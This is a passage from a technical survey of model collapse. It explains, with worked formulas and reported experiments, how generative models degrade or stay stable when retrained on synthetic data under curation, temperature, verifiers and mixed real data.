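For large K, the average of w rises in each round by its variance divided by its average. Curation therefore works fastest when outputs differ a lot in reward, and it stops only when they all have the same reward. This rule resembles Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection in genetics. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Those outputs keep their shares relative to one another, apart from random drift in finite batches.

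The same formula describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. The developer maximises reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The best solution is proportional to p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β). With large K, t rounds of curation therefore have the same effect as this training with β = 1/t, so the penalty gets weaker every round. Under curation, no developer has to choose the reward or even know what it is.

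Ferbach and colleagues tested this on an image generator and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the generated pictures within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. This reward wasn't tied to any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the classes' shares drifted apart. A developer who filters for "clear" pictures could therefore unintentionally change what the pictures show.

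When two thirds of the training data were real, the class shares stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. A simple bound explains the stability. Picking one of K outputs can raise an output's share at most K-fold. If each round uses λ curated outputs per real example, and the first model matches the real data, no output ever becomes more than

1 / (1 − λ(K − 1))

times as common as in the real data, provided that λ is below 1/(K − 1). For choices among four pictures and one curated picture per nine real ones, the factor is 1.5. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence by the logarithm of this factor.

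Real data protect less well against people who deliberately manipulate the selection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers manipulated the choices that fed back into an image generator, and adding a limited amount of real data did not defend against the attack.

### Sampling temperature

A model can also favour some outputs without any outside judge. Most language models have a temperature setting, T, that raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1 before sampling. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs more likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

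Under replacement, ten rounds at temperature 0.9 raise the original probabilities to the power (1/0.9)¹⁰ = 2.87, so odds of 2 to 1 become about 7 to 1. The odds reach 300 to 1 after 20 rounds and about 10⁵⁸ to 1 after 50. This growth accelerates because each round multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1.11, whereas a filter with fixed weights adds the same amount to that logarithm each round.

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) study accumulation in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*. They assume a finite set of possible outputs and a model that fits the pool closely. At temperature 1, the probabilities behave like the martingales of earlier sections if the fitting errors average out to zero. Below 1, the model very probably ends up producing only a few outputs, or a single one if the fit is exact. Above 1, some outputs may disappear and the rest become equally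 common. At any temperature other than 1, however close, the pool eventually loses the information in the original data.

These results describe the limit of endless growth, which a pool approaches slowly. Suppose the pool contains two answers in nearly equal numbers and the modeller refits after each small addition. At temperature 0.9, the difference between their shares grows like the pool size to the power 1/9, so it doubles when the pool becomes 512 times as large. At temperature 1.1, the difference halves when the pool becomes 2,048 times as large.

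At temperature 0.9, ten rounds of replacement raised the odds from 2:1 to about 7:1. Under accumulation, the pool must grow about 20,000-fold to produce the same change. If it grows only tenfold, the odds rise to 2.4:1. Marchi and colleagues predict that, without a preserved copy of the older internet, it will eventually be impossible to train a model effectively on web data. Their theorem supports this only for a web with vastly more generated text than original text.

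They also note that a limited amount of external data doesn't prevent the degeneration. For two answers that are equally common in the external data, the required amount is easy to find. Near an even split, each generated batch has 1/T times the imbalance of the pool, and an external share λ reduces this by a factor of 1 − λ. The even split is stable if (1 − λ)/T is below 1, which means

λ > 1 − T.

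At temperature 0.9, external data must therefore make up more than 10 percent of each batch. At 5 percent, whichever answer happens to get ahead ends up with a share of about 89 percent, and the other with about 11 percent. The threshold is the same under replacement and accumulation.

### When a verifier adds information

Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model's most likely outputs even more likely but adds no new information about the truth. A verifier (a person, program or second model that checks generated data) can add such information if its decisions depend on facts that the generator's parameters don't contain.

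In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its first answer was within 1 percent of the truth for 20 percent of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60 percent of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19 percent.

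Their theory deals with yes/no labels. Suppose a generator gets a label wrong with probability p, and a verifier accepts correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Without a verifier, the generator's data are usable only if fewer than half of its labels are wrong. If a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct labels and 45 percent of wrong ones, that threshold rises to two thirds, so a generator that is wrong 60 percent of the time still provides usable data.

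Feng and colleagues prove that, for a family of high-dimensional distributions and unlimited data, a classifier trained on the accepted labels matches the best possible classifier below this threshold and gets everything wrong above it. With finite data, the change is more gradual. In one simulation with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 accepted examples gave a better classifier than training on more.

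In the eigenvalue task, training on 10 million unverified examples, 50 times the original training set, produced a model that was worse than the generator. Perfect verification nearly doubled the accuracy. Models began to beat the generator when the calculated threshold reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to its error rate, but the generator's first answers were wrong about 80 percent of the time. One possible explanation is that wrong numerical answers are scattered over many values, so correct ones can prevail without being a majority.

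A better generator is not necessarily a better verifier. In a news-summarisation test, the language model Llama 2 wrote the summaries, and a fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries itself, chose which ones to keep. Its choices worked about as well as random ones, but training on Llama 2's own choices produced a model that beat the original generator. The process still used new real data, because the summaries covered news articles that were not in the generator's training set.

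Feng and colleagues' experiments cover a single round of selection. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds using an idea from boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. A weak source of correct answers can keep a model improving if the developer directs it at the examples that the model still gets wrong. The analysis relies on a dependable verifier, so it does not address what happens when the verifier makes systematic mistakes.

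### Where an imperfect verifier leads

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study linear regression with a verifier that accepts a generated example only if its label is close enough to the prediction of a fixed set of weights. They prove that if the inputs are chosen suitably and the batches grow without bound, the estimate converges to the verifier's weights. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

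Suppose, for example, that a model fits the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and the verifier accepts values within 2 of its own centre and rejects the rest. If the model's mean lies above that centre, the verifier cuts off more of the upper tail than of the lower one, so the mean of the accepted values is closer to the centre. When the gap between the model's mean and the centre is small, each round leaves about 77 percent of it. The verifier therefore halves the gap in under three rounds while rejecting only about 5 percent of the output. If it instead accepts values within 3 of its centre, it rejects about 0.3 percent and takes about 26 rounds to halve the gap.

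The table shows the mean squared error of the fitted mean when a verifier accepts only values within 2 of its centre. Errors are scaled so that the first fit, which uses 100 real points, has an error of 1. All later batches are very large.

| Distance of the verifier's centre from the truth | After 1 filtered round | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
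| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.92 | 2.25 |
| 0.30 | 1.06 | 4.78 | 7.68 | 9.00 |

In the long run, the verifier helps only if its centre is off from the truth by less than the typical error of the first fit, which is 0.1 here. A centre that is off by 0.15 reduces the error for three rounds and then makes the estimate worse than it was at the start. Yi and colleagues describe the same early gain and later reversal for mildly biased verifiers.

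Their model also keeps the amount of noise fixed, so it leaves out the loss of variety that filtering causes. If the modeller estimates the variance too, filtering lowers it even when the verifier's centre is exactly right, because the verifier removes the tails. In the example above, the fitted variance falls by 23 percent in the first filtered round.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The distance between its output and real images, on a standard measure, fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without the filter, quality deteriorated badly. But the verifier had been trained on all 60,000 digits, so the improvement probably came from information about real images that reached the generator through the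 verifier's selections. When verifiers were trained on fewer real images, the generator's quality plateaued early or declined.

### Models that learn from each other

On the web, a model's training data can include the output of many other models. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) study models that share some public data and also have their own private data. They find that training on each other's outputs can help models learn what others learned from private data, but can also make the models more alike.

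Suppose two models estimate the same parameter, but only model B has real data about it. In each round, model A learns from an equal mix of the two models' output, so its new estimate is the average of the two current ones. B gives half its weight to the same mix and half to its original real data. Ignoring sampling error, after ten rounds A's estimate has moved 96 percent of the way to B's original estimate, and B's is almost back where it started. If B instead learns only from the mix, both estimates move to the midpoint in the first round and stay there, so A gains as much accuracy as B loses.

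Vu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two copies of a small Llama language model. They fine-tuned one on science questions and the other on mathematics problems, along with public text, then ran 15 rounds of retraining. The table gives the loss (lower is better) and the cosine similarity of the two models' outputs (1 means they point in the same direction in a numerical representation of meaning).

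| Start → round 15 | Original data only | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model's loss on mathematics | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Mathematics model's loss on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Similarity of outputs on science | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.86 |
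| Similarity of outputs on mathematics | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

When half of the data was generated, each model improved on the other's subject and lost little on its own. Vu and colleagues warn that the models' growing similarity could spread the same biases everywhere. But some similarity is unavoidable, because two models that have learned to solve the same problems will give more similar answers.

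In the coin model, exchanging data slows the loss of variety but leaves every model with the same result. Take ten copies of the earlier model under replacement, starting with a 0.2 chance of heads and using 100 tosses per round. If each learns only from its own tosses, each eventually produces only heads or only tails, independently of the others. There is an 89 percent chance that the ten models don't all end up with the same outcome. If each learns from an equal mix of all ten models' tosses, their average behaves like a single coin with 1,000 tosses per round. Variety then halves every 693 rounds instead of every 69, but eventually all ten produce only heads or all ten produce only tails.

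In practice, models rarely exchange data so evenly. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw an arrow from one model to another whenever the second learns from the first. They count a model as collapsed if its error grows without bound relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. A fixed source is either real data or a model that no longer changes. They prove that a model collapses exactly when no fixed source can reach it, or when a chain of arrows leads to it from another model that no fixed source can reach. The theorem for linear regression assumes that batch sizes stay constant or grow slowly, and a version for more general estimators relies on large samples.

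By this rule, a model can collapse even if most of its data are real. Suppose a model estimates a mean from 90 percent real data and 10 percent output from a second model, which trains only on its own output. After T rounds, the second model's error is T/n, and one hundredth of that carries over to the first model. After 100 rounds, the first model's error is therefore twice that of a fit to real data, and after 1,000 rounds it is 11 times as large. If the 10 percent came from the first model's own output instead, its error would stay within about 1 percent of that of a fit to real data.

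Small changes in which models train on each other's data can have large effects. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a fixed model supplies data to four others, and none of them collapses. If the fixed model instead starts training on data from one of the four, the two form a closed loop, and all five models collapse, including one that also receives real data. But avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't mean that the other models approach the truth, because a fixed model's errors are never corrected.

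### Models that change the real data

A traffic forecast changes which roads people take, and a price forecast can change what sellers charge. New real data then depend on the model, so they no longer come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *Performative Prediction* and give a condition under which repeated retraining converges. Suppose that changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε in Wasserstein distance. Let γ be the smallest curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters, and let β limit how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. With unlimited data in each round, retraining converges to a single stable point if

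ε < γ/β.

For example, suppose sellers would charge 100 on average without a forecast, and each unit of the forecast price raises the actual price by ε. Fitting the average by least squares gives β = γ, so the condition is ε < 1. Each new forecast is

θₜ₊₁ = 100 + εθₜ.

With ε = 0.5, successive forecasts of 100, 150 and 175 approach 200. With ε = 1.1, they grow without limit. The stable forecast of 200 is accurate because it causes an average price of 200. Further retraining would not bring back the original average of 100, even though every data point is a real price.

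Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a related process in which a model's predictions join human labels in a growing dataset. They ask how much this amplifies existing biases, such as a link between gender and activity in photographs. Suppose each round adds m human labels and k model labels, and the model's predictions are never more than δ further from the human data than its training set is. The bias of the predictions can then exceed that of the human labels by at most

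δ(m + k)/m.

This is the earlier formula b/r, with the share of human labels as r. The value of δ depends on how the model turns probabilities into predictions. Suppose women make up 60 percent of the people cooking in a set of photographs, and the pictures give no other clue about gender. A model that always chooses the more likely label will predict "woman" every time. The share of women in the dataset then rises towards 80 percent if half of all new labels come from this model, and towards 96 percent if nine tenths do. A model that instead samples labels in proportion to their probabilities will predict "woman" 60 percent of the time, so the share stays the same on average. In tests with images and text, Taori and Hashimoto found that models were more stable when their outputs resembled samples from the training data.

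*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the curation model of Ferbach and colleagues to users who gradually come to like what the model shows them. With fixed preferences, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. When preferences adapt, any output can become the only one that remains if it starts out common enough and close enough to what users already like, unless another output has the same features.

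Wei and colleagues prove that real data can remove this dependence on the starting point. If the generated share is small enough, the model and the preferences always converge to the same equilibrium. The share their proof allows depends on how sharply users distinguish between outputs. At the value used in the paper's main experiments, it is less than one generated example in ten billion, which is far too strict for practical use. In those experiments, though, the class shares stayed close to even with 10 percent generated data, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats.

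Without real data, aeroplanes, the initially preferred class, grew from about 10 percent of the pictures to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. However, these runs are weak evidence about the effect of changing preferences. Users' preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output each round, so the original preference still had 82 percent of its weight at the end. Fixed preferences would probably have given almost the same result.

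The choice of real data also affects the equilibrium. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 percent of the generated pictures, although users preferred aeroplanes. When half the training data was real and split equally among all ten classes, these four classes each ended below the target, at 6 to 8 percent. When the real data contained more of the four classes, each stayed above 8 percent, even though only a third of the training data was real.

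## What have experiments with language and image models found?

A fitted mean with known variance has only one source of error, so the theory can follow it exactly. A neural network has several at once, and a chain of networks can get worse without revealing why. Shumailov and colleagues separate three sources:

- Sampling error comes from the finite size of each batch and disappears as batches grow.
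- Expressivity error arises when no setting of the parameters can reproduce the true distribution.
- Optimisation error comes from the training procedure, such as a bias in gradient descent, and remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Expressivity error alone does not build up from round to round. Suppose half of the real data scatter around −2 and half around +2, each with variance 1, and the modeller fits a single normal distribution. With unlimited data, the first fit has mean 0 and variance 5 and does not reproduce the two clusters. The second model is fitted to data from that normal distribution, which it can match perfectly, so nothing changes after round 1. Damage grows over the rounds only if one of the other two errors is present or the method of drawing outputs from the model is biased. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForTIFAI*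 that common ways of generating text favour likely sequences, so even a perfect model would produce a distorted sample.

### A small model and Wikipedia text

In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had the model predict the 64 tokens after each 64-token block in the training set, and trained the next model on those predictions. They continued for nine rounds of generated data and repeated the whole chain five times.

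OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on real test text before fine-tuning and 34 after training on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. When each later model was trained only on its predecessor's output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The later models were clearly worse than the first fine-tuned model, but still much better than OPT-125m before fine-tuning.

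In a second version of the experiment, each round's training data included a random tenth of the original data, and perplexity rose only slightly. This fits the theory for training that keeps some real data, but the models were also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

The average doesn't show what happened in the tails, so Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, trained on real data, to measure how likely each piece of text from later models was. More and more of the text became highly predictable, as one would expect if rare content was disappearing. But a growing share was text that the first model would almost never have written. In a model that only stores word frequencies, sampling error alone can't explain this growth in unlikely text, because resampling can remove items but can't add new ones.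 This unlikely text consists of mistakes, so it doesn't replace the rare content that the models lost.

This experiment is also a weak test of the paper's own theory, which treats sampling error as the main cause. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so the same model and prompt always give the same text. This makes the chain more like the earlier examples with a temperature below 1 than the coin example. The prompts also came from the original articles in every round, so real text kept entering the chain even when no training data was preserved, much as in a regression that reuses real inputs with generated labels.

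### Biased sampling in image generators

Alemohammad and colleagues studied image generators under replacement, with a growing pool of data, and with fresh real data in every round. The experiment with a growing pool of face pictures, described earlier, ended in a plateau. According to Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, variety fell under replacement in diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures step by step, and in StyleGAN-2, an older type of generator.

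Their theory includes a sampling bias λ, which describes how strongly the generator favours typical outputs. For a normal distribution, each round multiplies the expected variance by λ. With λ = 0.9, the variance halves in under seven rounds, whatever the batch size. Without this bias, sampling error alone would take about 7,000 rounds to halve the variance in a typical run with 10,000 points per round. So if a generator loses variety within a few rounds of training on large batches, biased sampling is a much more likely cause than finite batches.

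### Stories, molecules and faces

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compared replacing data with accumulating it, using models trained from scratch in every round. Its language models had between 9 and 125 million parameters and were trained on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data were therefore generated, though by models outside the chain.

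Under replacement, the loss on test stories rose steadily for every model size, and by round 8 the largest model was writing invented words such as "possibilitant". Under accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. The theory for means does not predict a fall, because in it accumulated generated data can only add error. The loss probably fell partly because later models trained on more data and for more steps. In a control experiment, replacement models trained on equally large datasets still got worse, but more slowly, as the regression theory predicts.

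The loss also stayed level or fell under accumulation when the models generated stories at temperature 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of sampling temperature. If two continuations have real odds of 2 to 1 and each model fits its pool exactly, the generated batches push the odds in the pool to about 10 to 1 by round 5. That should raise the loss considerably. The extra training may have hidden some of this effect, or small models trained for a single pass may fit the pool too loosely for it to appear.

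The other two experiments produced different patterns. GeoDiff, a diffusion model, learned the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules from 40,000 examples, over eight rounds. Under replacement, most of the damage came in the first round of training on generated data, and later rounds added little. Accumulated sampling error would have grown by a similar amount each round, so a single jump looks more like expressivity error, or another error that the first model makes and later ones copy.

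Variational autoencoders, which compress each picture into a few numbers and reconstruct it, were trained on pictures of celebrities' faces. Under replacement, where generated pictures took the place of the old data each round, they ended up producing a single type of face. Under accumulation, where the old data was kept, the test error still rose, but much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer in details such as glasses. This fits the earlier result that keeping old data limits random errors but only slows the growth of errors that go in the same direction every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also notes that another group, using a different architecture and much less data, had found rapid deterioration even with accumulation.

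### Larger language models and a fixed budget

Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for about ten rounds on HelpSteer2, a set of instructions and answers, with around 12,500 examples per round. At all three sizes, the loss on real answers rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation. Two of their five tests of a fixed training budget also used language models, one fine-tuned on instructions and one trained from scratch on TinyStories. Both results were consistent with the earlier finding that training on a fixed budget falls between replacement and full accumulation.

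They also asked whether the amount of real data or its share matters more, and found that the effect of each depends on the other. Adding a little generated data lowered the test loss when real data were scarce, but any generated data raised it when real data were plentiful. As in the earlier example of kernel density estimation, generated examples can smooth out a poor fit to a small sample without adding new facts about the world.

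For a language model, the sample size that determines sampling error is the number of examples for each context, which here may often be just one. If the 12,500 examples instead behaved like independent draws from a simple list of possible answers, ten rounds would remove less than 0.1 percent of the variety, and sampling error would be an unlikely explanation for the damage under replacement.

### Fresh photographs at four rates

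Those experiments added no new real data after round 1. Turgeman and Tirer did add new real data, using a diffusion model and CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Ferbach and colleagues had used. Round 1 had 5,000 real pictures, and each of the next eight rounds added 5,000 more pictures to the pool. The latest model generated a fixed share of each new batch, and training treated real and generated pictures alike.

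The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real pictures. Lower values are better. The last column shows the result of training only on the real pictures in the final pool.

| Generated share of each new batch | FID at round 1 | FID at round 9 | FID at round 9, real pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 33.8 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
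| 75% | 33.8 | Above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 33.8 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

The results broadly follow the theory for normal distributions. Training with any fresh real pictures produced a better model than the first, and results always worsened as the share of generated pictures rose. Without fresh pictures, the distance grew by a sixth, though more slowly in the last rounds. A developer who could identify the generated pictures would do better to discard them, especially when they were the majority.

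In the chain with 75 percent generated pictures, FID fell to 27 by round 3 and then stopped improving, although 1,250 new real pictures arrived every round. The theory for a mean instead predicts slow but continuing progress. A small error added by the network in every fit would explain the plateau, because a fixed error b per fit eventually grows to b/r, or 4b when the real share r is a quarter. But Turgeman and Tirer also changed the training procedure for this chain from round 4, starting each model from its predecessor's weights with a lower learning rate. They suggest that better training or a larger network might remove the plateau.

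### A chain with less and less real text

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested language models on a growing dataset with a shrinking share of real text. They ran six rounds with LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which each have about a billion parameters. In each round, the latest model rewrote the entire previous dataset, and the researchers added one new portion of real text. The real share therefore fell from 100 percent to about 17 percent. Generated text replaced every earlier real portion, so this was not accumulation, even though the dataset grew.

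They also proposed a remedy called truncated cross-entropy, which ignores any training token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, here 0.9, so that the model trains on less predictable text. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.2-1B on Wikipedia text, in percent of questions answered correctly. BLiMP tests grammar, HellaSwag tests common sense, and the retention test measures how well the model can tell true from false statements about its training text.

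| Test | Standard loss, round 1 → round 6 | Truncated loss, round 1 → round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 75.1 → 63.3 | 76.8 → 63.6 |
| HellaSwag | 58.5 → 45.7 | 61.8 → 48.4 |
| Retention | 64.0 → 69.2 | 64.8 → 71.4 |

Sampling error would not produce this decline. For the mean of a normal distribution, the same workflow gives a mean squared error of

(1/n) × (T + 1)/(2T)

after T rounds, where n is the size of each real portion. By round 6, the error would have fallen to 58 percent of its first value, because the real text keeps adding information. A fixed error b in every fit would instead grow to b(T + 1)/2, or 3.5 times b. The fall in the grammar and common-sense scores therefore points to biased generation or to the training procedure, which made ten passes over the data in every round. So much training on Wikipedia articles could also have made the models forget other things they knew.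 Retention presumably rose because later models had seen more of the text that the questions covered.

The truncated loss already had an advantage over the standard loss on grammar and common sense before any generated data was introduced, and that advantage had shrunk by the end. The gap widened only on retention. Results were more favourable on a second dataset, which mixed Wikipedia with common-sense and mathematics problems. There, the truncated loss kept LLaMA's grammar score at 77.6 percent, compared with 72.1 percent for the standard loss.

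Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reported on a study of this method in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. According to the article, models tolerated a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times higher before collapse set in. In the preprint, the figure of 2.3 compares numbers of rounds. The chain rewrites the first portion of text every round, and the figure compares how many rounds a model's score on facts from that portion stays above 75 percent. The score fell below that level between the first and second rewriting with the standard loss, and after about three rewritings with the truncated loss. The preprint's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

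The normal distribution shows why such a remedy needs careful tuning. Ignoring points near the centre widens the next fit, which can offset a sampling bias. With λ = 0.9, offsetting the bias requires ignoring about the most central 10 percent of the data. Ignoring fewer points only delays the collapse, and ignoring more makes the variance grow without limit, as happened in one of the paper's simulations.

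### Training twice on the same answer

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, examined the steps of one retraining chain to find which one harmed the model. In each of five rounds, the language model Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 factual questions and then trained on its own answers. They ran the chain three times and tested the models on 600 multiple-choice questions.

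Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent. The chance that the model was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one stayed near 0.71. But the model became overconfident. Its confidence was calibrated at the start, and after five rounds of retraining it was 4.9 percentage points higher than its accuracy. On the 20 percent of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 87 to 80 percent.

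Retraining on one's own answers doesn't have to cause this. Suppose the model gives answer y the probability p(y) and draws its answers exactly from those probabilities. Each answer pushes the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(y), so the average push is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. This is the neural-network counterpart of the martingale property. Single answers move the model at random, but training has no preferred direction.

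The standard chain broke this balance in two ways. It used top-p sampling, a common setting that drops the least probable tokens, here those outside the top 95 percent of the probability. It also trained on each answer twice. The second pass pushes the model further towards the same answer, whereas the pushes from two fresh answers would partly cancel out. Sumit and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured the entropy of the model's answers.

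| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Entropy left after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling | 79.5% | 40% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | 54% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% | 60% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% | 79% |
| One pass, exact sampling | About 100% | 101% |

The third row has as many training steps as the fourth but loses more entropy, so the damage comes from repetition and not just from the amount of training. Top-p sampling also gets worse as the chain goes on. When one token has a probability of at least 95 percent, the model always picks it, and the share of steps where this happened rose from 73 percent at the start to 90 percent after five rounds.

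The experiment in the last row comes closest of these language-model experiments to the conditions of the theory, and the loss of entropy disappears. However, this result comes from a single run, and five rounds are too few for slow random drift to show.

When correct reference answers replaced half of the generated ones, entropy roughly tripled in four rounds and the model became underconfident by 19 percentage points instead of returning to its original state. Training with truncated cross-entropy kept the model's confidence close to its accuracy, but the entropy of its answers still halved. Rescaling the model's probabilities after training, until their average entropy matched that of the calibrated first model, removed most of the overconfidence and worked almost as well as recalibrating with the correct answers.

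### The same random numbers every round

The fastest collapse in recent experiments depended on one line of code. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own continuations of Wikipedia text. Each round used 2,100 continuations and started from the original pretrained weights, so only text passed from one model to the next.

vLLM, the software that generated the text, draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by that number, and picks the token with the highest result, so a small number favors a token. When the user sets a single seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch uses the same random numbers at the same position, and the same tokens are favored there in every text. If the next round uses that seed again, those tokens are favored again.

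A token with probability p and random number x is chosen in a share

exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

of the texts. Suppose p is 0.1 and x is also 0.1, which is a fairly lucky draw. The token then appears at that position in 41 percent of the texts. If the next model learns this share exactly and meets the same random number, the share rises to 86 percent, and one round later to 98 percent. With new random numbers in each round, the expected share would stay at 10 percent.

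Liu and Han varied the two conditions separately. The table shows the share of distinct four-word sequences in the generated text, before retraining and after three rounds.

| Random numbers | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts, same in every round | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Shared by all texts, new in every round | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Separate for each text, same in every round | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
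| Separate for each text, new in every round | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Only the combination of sharing and repetition caused a rapid loss of variety. In the chains that collapsed fastest, a single phrase appeared in 99 to 100 percent of the texts. The effect also persisted in the weights. When Liu and Han gave each text its own random numbers again, the retrained StableLM-2-1.6B still opened 46 percent of its texts with the favoured phrase.

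They report that one peer-reviewed experiment with Gemma-2-27B shared a seed in this way, and that its published data contain similar repetition. But the flaw can't explain every early result, because the 2024 experiment with OPT-125m used beam search, which doesn't depend on random draws.

With independent random numbers, five of the eight models changed slowly, which is consistent with the theory. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, but their four-word sequences remained varied because nonsense rarely repeats itself. A measure of variety can therefore stay high while a model fails. A second measure, based on perplexity, did detect the change. Sampling error is unlikely to have made three models incoherent so quickly when it left the other five nearly intact.

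### Code models that check their own work

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) add a selection step to recursive retraining. In each round, a model writes programs, a filter chooses 5,000 of them, and the model trains on those. Most of the experiments used SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and others used StarCoder2, Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama. Some filters used fixed outside rules, such as whether a program compiles, while others used the model's own judgement.

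Every chain ended with lower scores on programming problems than it started with. Fixed rules kept the programs executable and sometimes slowed the decline. This agrees with the theory of selection, because a compiler check pushes the model towards valid code but can't distinguish valid programs that solve the problem from those that don't.

Self-review often looked good at first and then stopped working. In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs kept rising while fewer of the programs were correct. Song and colleagues prove that once the reviewer accepts all of the model's outputs at the same rate, the chain is equivalent to one without a filter. Here the same model generated and reviewed the outputs, so the filter added no outside information.

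### How far the experiments reach

The experiments are short, mostly ten rounds or fewer, so they can't test what the theory predicts as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The errors that appear first are mostly systematic. Beam search, top-p sampling, repeated passes and shared random numbers all change a model within a few rounds, long before independent sampling errors would add up to much when batches are large.

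The effects of model size and training method are hard to separate. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* trained language models from scratch with at most 125 million parameters, whereas Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 27 billion. A pretrained model contains a lot of information about real text. If every round starts again from the pretrained weights, as in *Break Step*, every round also starts with that information, which probably slows the damage. Sumit and colleagues and Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues instead continued training the previous model, so errors could build up in the weights as well as in the data.

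The finding that accumulating data works better than replacing it has the broadest support. It held for text, molecules and faces, and for language models from 9 million to 27 billion parameters. There is less evidence about causes. Only Sumit and colleagues varied both sampling and repetition within one chain, and none of these experiments isolated the effect of expressivity by running many rounds with networks that differed only in size. Turgeman and Tirer's photograph experiments are the most direct test of fresh real data, but they used one run at each share.

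## Do these conditions hold for the models now being trained?

The worst outcomes in the theory require replacement, where each model learns only from its predecessor's output. Schaeffer and colleagues call this highly unrealistic because existing web data isn't deleted after a model is trained. They argue for giving more weight to studies that resemble real pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In their view, computing power and datasets are now growing and data quality is improving, while generated text accumulates alongside older text and the share of real data falls.

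### Old data, new models and few rounds

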